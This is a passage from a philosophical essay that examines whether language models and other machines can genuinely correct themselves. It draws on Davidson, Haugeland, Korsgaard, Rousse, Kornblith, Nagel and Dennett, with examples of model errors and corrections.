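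Lucas says that any system that got the Gödel question right would not be a machine "within the meaning of the act", so no system's performance could refute his conclusion. He accepts that people might one day build such a system out of valves and relays, and he would call it a mind. His argument therefore doesn't rule out an artificial system that corrects itself, although it might rule out calling it a machine. It also gives no reason to think that infants or dogs are more than machines, since neither can follow Gödel's proof.

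### Belief and the idea of being wrong

The American philosopher Donald Davidson wrote in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it could be mistaken. In a later essay, "Rational Animals", Davidson defends this with an example. He believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. If he is surprised, and not just startled, he must be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now. That awareness is a belief about a belief. His argument is roughly as follows:

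1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised by some things.
2. Being surprised involves realising that an earlier belief was false, which takes the concept of a belief.
3. The concept of a belief includes the idea of an objective truth that a belief can fail to match.
4. Only creatures that communicate in language have that idea.
5. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

If this is right, nothing can think without the ability to recognise an error. But Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and admits that he doesn't know how to prove the fourth step, so he offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell which direction an object was in but not how far away it was, because finding the distance takes a second viewpoint. Two creatures who talk about the same object give each other that second viewpoint, and with it the idea that the object is a certain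 way regardless of what either of them thinks.

The first step is also open to doubt. Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat went up a maple. Suppose the dog later gives up on the oak and tries the maple. It has changed its behavior in response to failure, apparently without any thought about its earlier belief. Davidson would conclude that the dog had no belief, but a critic can just as well conclude that having a belief doesn't require the concept of belief. Davidson also doubts that the dog has a belief because nothing settles whether it thinks the cat went up that oak or up the oldest tree in sight, which happens to be the same tree.

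On this view, behaviour can be evidence for or against something's being a thinker. Davidson holds that an observer can, in good conditions, tell what someone believes, and that conversation is enough to show a grasp of the difference between belief and truth. He leaves open whether "all that prevents computers from being rational is their genesis". A language model converses, so it seems to do well on his test, but his analogy also requires an object that both speakers deal with. A chat model that receives only text has no such object, though an agent that runs a program and reads the result arguably does.

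Davidson warns against crediting a heat-seeking missile with a desire to destroy aircraft, since it moves as it does only because its designers had that desire. The comparison fits language models badly, because LLaMA's developers had never considered the building for which it rejected 67.5 as the number of occupied flats.

The argument implies that newborn infants don't have thoughts, and Davidson believed that it also rules out thought in every animal except humans. It allows for corrections that people make without noticing, such as looking back after a mistaken eye movement. Davidson doesn't require awareness on every occasion, but those corrections then look much like the dog's.

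### Refusing to accept what cannot be so

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that correcting oneself takes more than having the idea of error. In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he said that nobody who "didn't give a damn" when theory and observation conflicted could be a scientist. In *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, the philosopher Henry Jackman explains the underlying theory with the example of someone who sees an animal across a field and takes it for a deer, then gets closer and takes it for a cow. The two sightings conflict only if the person holds that deer don't turn into cows and won't accept that this one did. The person then has to conclude that one of the sightings was wrong.

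The argument can be set out like this:

1. A thought is about something only if it can be wrong, in a way that depends on the thing itself.
2. Findings can show one another to be wrong only if the thinker has standards that rule out most combinations of them.
3. Standards rule nothing out unless the thinker insists on them, which means tracking down the error or, failing that, giving up the standards.
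4. Computers execute whatever program has the highest priority and can't refuse.
5. So computers don't insist on anything, and what they produce is about the world only in the borrowed sense in which a map is.

Haugeland's own reply to another argument undermines the fourth step. The philosopher John Searle had imagined himself carrying out a program's rules for answering questions in Chinese, and argued that since he wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would the program. Haugeland answers that nobody claimed the processor would understand Chinese, only that the whole system might. The same reply applies to refusal. A processor can't decline an instruction, and presumably a neuron can't decline to fire, but a system made of such parts might still decline to accept a conclusion. Haugeland considers the suggestion that people who refuse on grounds of conscience are also following a higher-priority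 rule, and calls it "absurd, and even vile", which may be right, but he doesn't give a reason.

When LLaMA rejected its 67.5 flats, it did much of what the third step describes. Its standards ruled out the result, and it went back and found the number that was wrong. But language models also let impossible results stand, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it answered −96 crayons. This inconsistency is good evidence that the models don't insist on their standards in Haugeland's sense, but that evidence could disappear if the models behaved better. Someone might object that even a model that never let an impossible result stand wouldn't care about being right. In that case, behaviour can't show whether something cares, and the objector needs some other way to tell that people do.

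Jackman raises a different problem for Haugeland's account, on which being an animal is part of our standard for being a cat. If biologists discovered that all cats had always been robots, most of us would say that we had been wrong about cats. On Haugeland's account, the discovery would instead show that there had never been any cats. Our standards can prove unworkable on this view, but not false. This is awkward for a theory of what makes human thought answerable to the world, since changing a standard is among the deepest corrections people make. Jackman adds that if rationality is the standard for having beliefs, people can't strictly have inconsistent sets of beliefs, although almost everyone does.

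Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers are good at, from judgment. Smith describes judgment as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and says that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to it. He argues that a system capable of judgment must distinguish things from its representations of them, and what is possible from what is not. It must also care about these distinctions because something is at stake. Researchers could test whether a system makes the distinctions, for example by checking whether an agent relies on its notes or the actual file when the two disagree. It is much less clear what would count as a test of caring.

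Smith treats judgment as an ideal and accepts that people often fall short of it. Haugeland says that the readiness to give up a whole way of understanding things is present "at least sometimes and in some people". Since people meet this standard only sometimes, it can mark a difference in kind between people and programs only if programs never meet it. Haugeland also thought that, as far as we know, this sort of thinking distinguishes humans from other animals.

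### Stepping back

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard begins her account of where moral obligations get their authority with the ability to step back from one's own mind. The course notes *Reflective deliberation* reproduce the central passage. Korsgaard perceives something and has a powerful impulse to believe it. She then steps back from the impulse and asks, "Is this perception really a reason to believe?" She writes that a reflective mind can't settle for the perception alone because it needs a reason.

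Korsgaard's account suggests an argument about self-correction, though she wasn't writing about computers. If people make a belief their own by endorsing it for a reason, they correct themselves by withdrawing that endorsement for a reason. Replacing one impulse with another isn't self-correction. When a model writes "75" and then "no, 85", the second answer might only have replaced the first in this way.

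The best-known difficulty is a regress. If people must inspect an impulse to believe before relying on it, they must also inspect the verdict of that inspection, and then the verdict on that verdict. They have to stop somewhere and rely on a judgement they haven't inspected, but then it is unclear why an uninspected verdict has more authority than an uninspected impulse.

Researchers can test part of the argument by changing the reasons in front of a person or a model and seeing whether the verdict changes too, but they can't directly observe whether anyone has endorsed the result. On Korsgaard's account, people have the capacity to step back but don't have to use it all the time, so someone who says that the ball costs 10 cents and moves on is still a reflective being. Other animals, on her view, lack the capacity. *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a response to Korsgaard, notes that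 the question of whether to go along with something arises only for beliefs, acts and intentions. Nobody can decide whether to be mortal, for example, and presumably nobody decides to make the fast corrections of wrong keypresses, which come too quickly for any stepping back.

### Revising for a reason

The philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, draws on both Haugeland and Korsgaard and applies their ideas to current AI. Reflective self-consciousness, for Rousse, involves a unified standpoint from which someone takes a position on how things are and revises it in light of reasons. An artificial system with such a standpoint would need to do four things:

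- store what it asserts as commitments that last from one interaction to the next
- detect conflicts among those commitments, and between them and the evidence
- resolve the conflicts because it is oriented toward the truth, and not because the result will please someone
- revise a commitment when something it encounters shows the commitment to be wrong, in a way that outlasts the conversation.

Rousse argues that language models "clearly fail" to be answerable for what they write. In Rousse's view, a model that replies, "You are right, I was mistaken," is producing a suitable response to the conversation, which Rousse calls causal updating. It isn't withdrawing a claim because the world has shown the claim to be false, which Rousse calls normative revision.

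Part of Rousse's evidence is that models often give in to unsupported challenges, whereas a system with commitments would sometimes hold its ground. This is a reasonable test, and some models now do fairly well on it. In experiments by Lachenmaier and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all their right answers when challenged. But GPT-4o also kept most of its wrong ones, and Claude often gave in on problems that had no answer.

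A lasting memory file would meet part of the first requirement, because a model could find its earlier claims there and withdraw them. Rousse would also want the model to treat those claims as positions it had taken, not just as text. It is hard to say what that would involve beyond defending the claims when the evidence supports them and retracting them when it doesn't.

Rousse says that revising a claim *because* it is mistaken "exceeds mere causal updating". By that standard, a model might not be correcting itself even if it withdrew claims when an objection was good, kept them when the objection was bad, and did so on unfamiliar subjects. But when people revise a belief for a good reason, something in their brains also causes the change, so a causal explanation of a model's correction doesn't show that the model had no reason for it.

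Rousse offers the requirements as targets for designers and doesn't claim that no program could meet them. But Rousse also suggests that a system without conscious experience could be morally competent and still be unable to "give a damn", the paper's phrase for answerability. If giving a damn requires experience, a system without it could meet all the functional requirements and still not be answerable.

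Rousse says a cat that comes running at the sound of a tin opener doesn't qualify, because it can't ask whether the noise is good evidence of a meal. If applied strictly, the requirement that commitments last would also exclude some people. Someone with severe amnesia can find and fix a mistake in a sum, then forget doing so within minutes. Most of us would say this person had corrected themselves.

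### Whether reflection deserves its reputation

Hilary Kornblith rejects the assumption behind these last arguments, that reflection is a special way of thinking. *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith* (2015), a review of one of his books, summarises his view that reflective processes are not different in kind from unreflective ones. He says a belief about one's own belief has no "second-order magic" and comes from ordinary psychological processes, which sometimes respond to reasons and sometimes do not.

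Kornblith also argues that when people reflect on their beliefs, they think they are screening out errors, but far more often than not they just approve what they already believed and become more confident in it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of his *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* quotes him as saying that some of the mechanisms involved can act as "cognitive yes-men". If he is right, reflection can't be what separates people from programs, because it isn't a separate kind of process and usually doesn't screen out errors.

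This argument is easier to test than most, and the evidence is mixed. People who started with a wrong answer to a reasoning problem seldom corrected it by thinking longer, as Kornblith would expect. But when the Illinois students changed their exam answers, they improved them about twice as often as they made them worse. His description of reflection as "almost useless for improving our reliability" is therefore too strong, at least when people can choose which answers to revisit. The argument doesn't exclude anyone from knowing things, because it doesn't make reflection a condition of knowledge.

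Jennifer Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, finds a tension in Kornblith's position. He says that reflection is much like the rest of our thinking, but also that it creates an illusion about how well it serves us. If reflection is so ordinary, it is unclear why it would seem so much better than it is. Nagel argues that reflection works best in company. When someone asks why you believe something, you set out your reasons in steps. If your belief is wrong, you may well be inventing the steps, and alone you would probably just become more confident. But other people can see where the steps go wrong, even if you don't know where your reasons really came from, so the illusion that you do know usually does little harm.

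Nagel tested a version of this on GPT-4 using a problem about ordering pizzas for a basketball tournament. When the model worked through the problem in steps, it reached the right answer, 39, and then accurately explained how it had got there. When Nagel made it answer in one short sentence, it answered 61. Asked to explain the 61, it calculated 41, wrote that this was a mistake, and ended up with 64. Nagel takes this as support for Kornblith's claim that reflection is worst when people most need it. The test used only one problem and an old model, and newer reasoning models would normally work through the steps before answering. But people didn't do well either in Trouche and colleagues' second experiment, where they had to justify a quick answer after giving it.

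### Whether there are beliefs to revise

Even if reflection isn't special, a model might have no beliefs to reflect on. Nagel thinks language models have some beliefs, at least in a loose sense. Google's PaLM often failed word problems that it could solve by writing out the steps. Writing them out helped because PaLM already handled each step correctly. Nagel argues that a model that consistently treats 3 + 6 as 9 can meaningfully be said to believe that the sum is 9. Rousse disagrees, arguing that a belief is a commitment that its owner must be ready to defend or withdraw, and that models make no such commitment to what they write.

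If consistent dispositions are enough for belief, whether a model has a belief will depend on the model and the question. There is little point in attributing a belief about a problem to a model that abandons a right answer as soon as someone asks, "Are you sure?" Tsui's models, by contrast, left "The answer is 3" uncorrected in their own replies but objected when a user wrote the same thing. It seems reasonable to say that they believed the answer was 2 all along and failed to act on that belief.

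Much human self-correction doesn't involve revising beliefs either. Levelt's speakers who said "red" and changed it to "blue" mostly knew the dot was blue and were just fixing a slip of the tongue. So if models have no beliefs, it follows at most that they can't correct mistaken beliefs. It doesn't follow that a model that writes the wrong digit and replaces it is doing something different in kind from a speaker who corrects the wrong colour word.

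### Doing the job

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, whether neurons or computer chips carry it out. Their reply to the arguments above is short:

1. Correcting oneself means detecting errors in one's own work and repairing them by the right standards.
2. A program can do this.
3. So a program can correct itself, and nothing further is missing.

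The obvious objection is that the standards belong to someone else. Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, answers it with the example of a vending machine built to accept American quarters. Someone moves the machine to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size. Whether this is an error depends on what its owners now use the machine for, not on anything inside it. Dennett thinks people are in the same position, except that natural selection gave them their purposes. If he is right, a model isn't different from people just because its standards came from its developers and its training.

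The definition may also include too much. Some computer memory stores extra bits with its data, which let it detect that a bit has flipped, work out which one, and flip it back. That is error detection, localisation and correction in a few lines of logic, but hardly anyone would say that the memory had realised it was wrong. Lucas imagines a similar case, in which a machine proves both a statement and its negation, then discards the longer proof. Its output looks consistent, but it keeps the faulty axiom and will use it again. He says that people who find a contradiction look for the assumption that caused it and give it up everywhere.

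A functionalist can agree with Lucas about this machine, because "by the right standards" covers how a system reaches its corrections as well as which corrections it makes. Studying a program's inner workings and trying it on new cases would show whether it had removed the cause of an error or only hidden the result. The functionalist view is therefore easy to test, and it excludes no person or animal for lacking language or a long memory. The computer memory is a harder case. A functionalist can either accept that it corrects itself in a very small way or add a requirement, such as the ability to question the standard as well as apply it. This requirement brings the view closer to Haugeland's, but it still concerns what a system can do.
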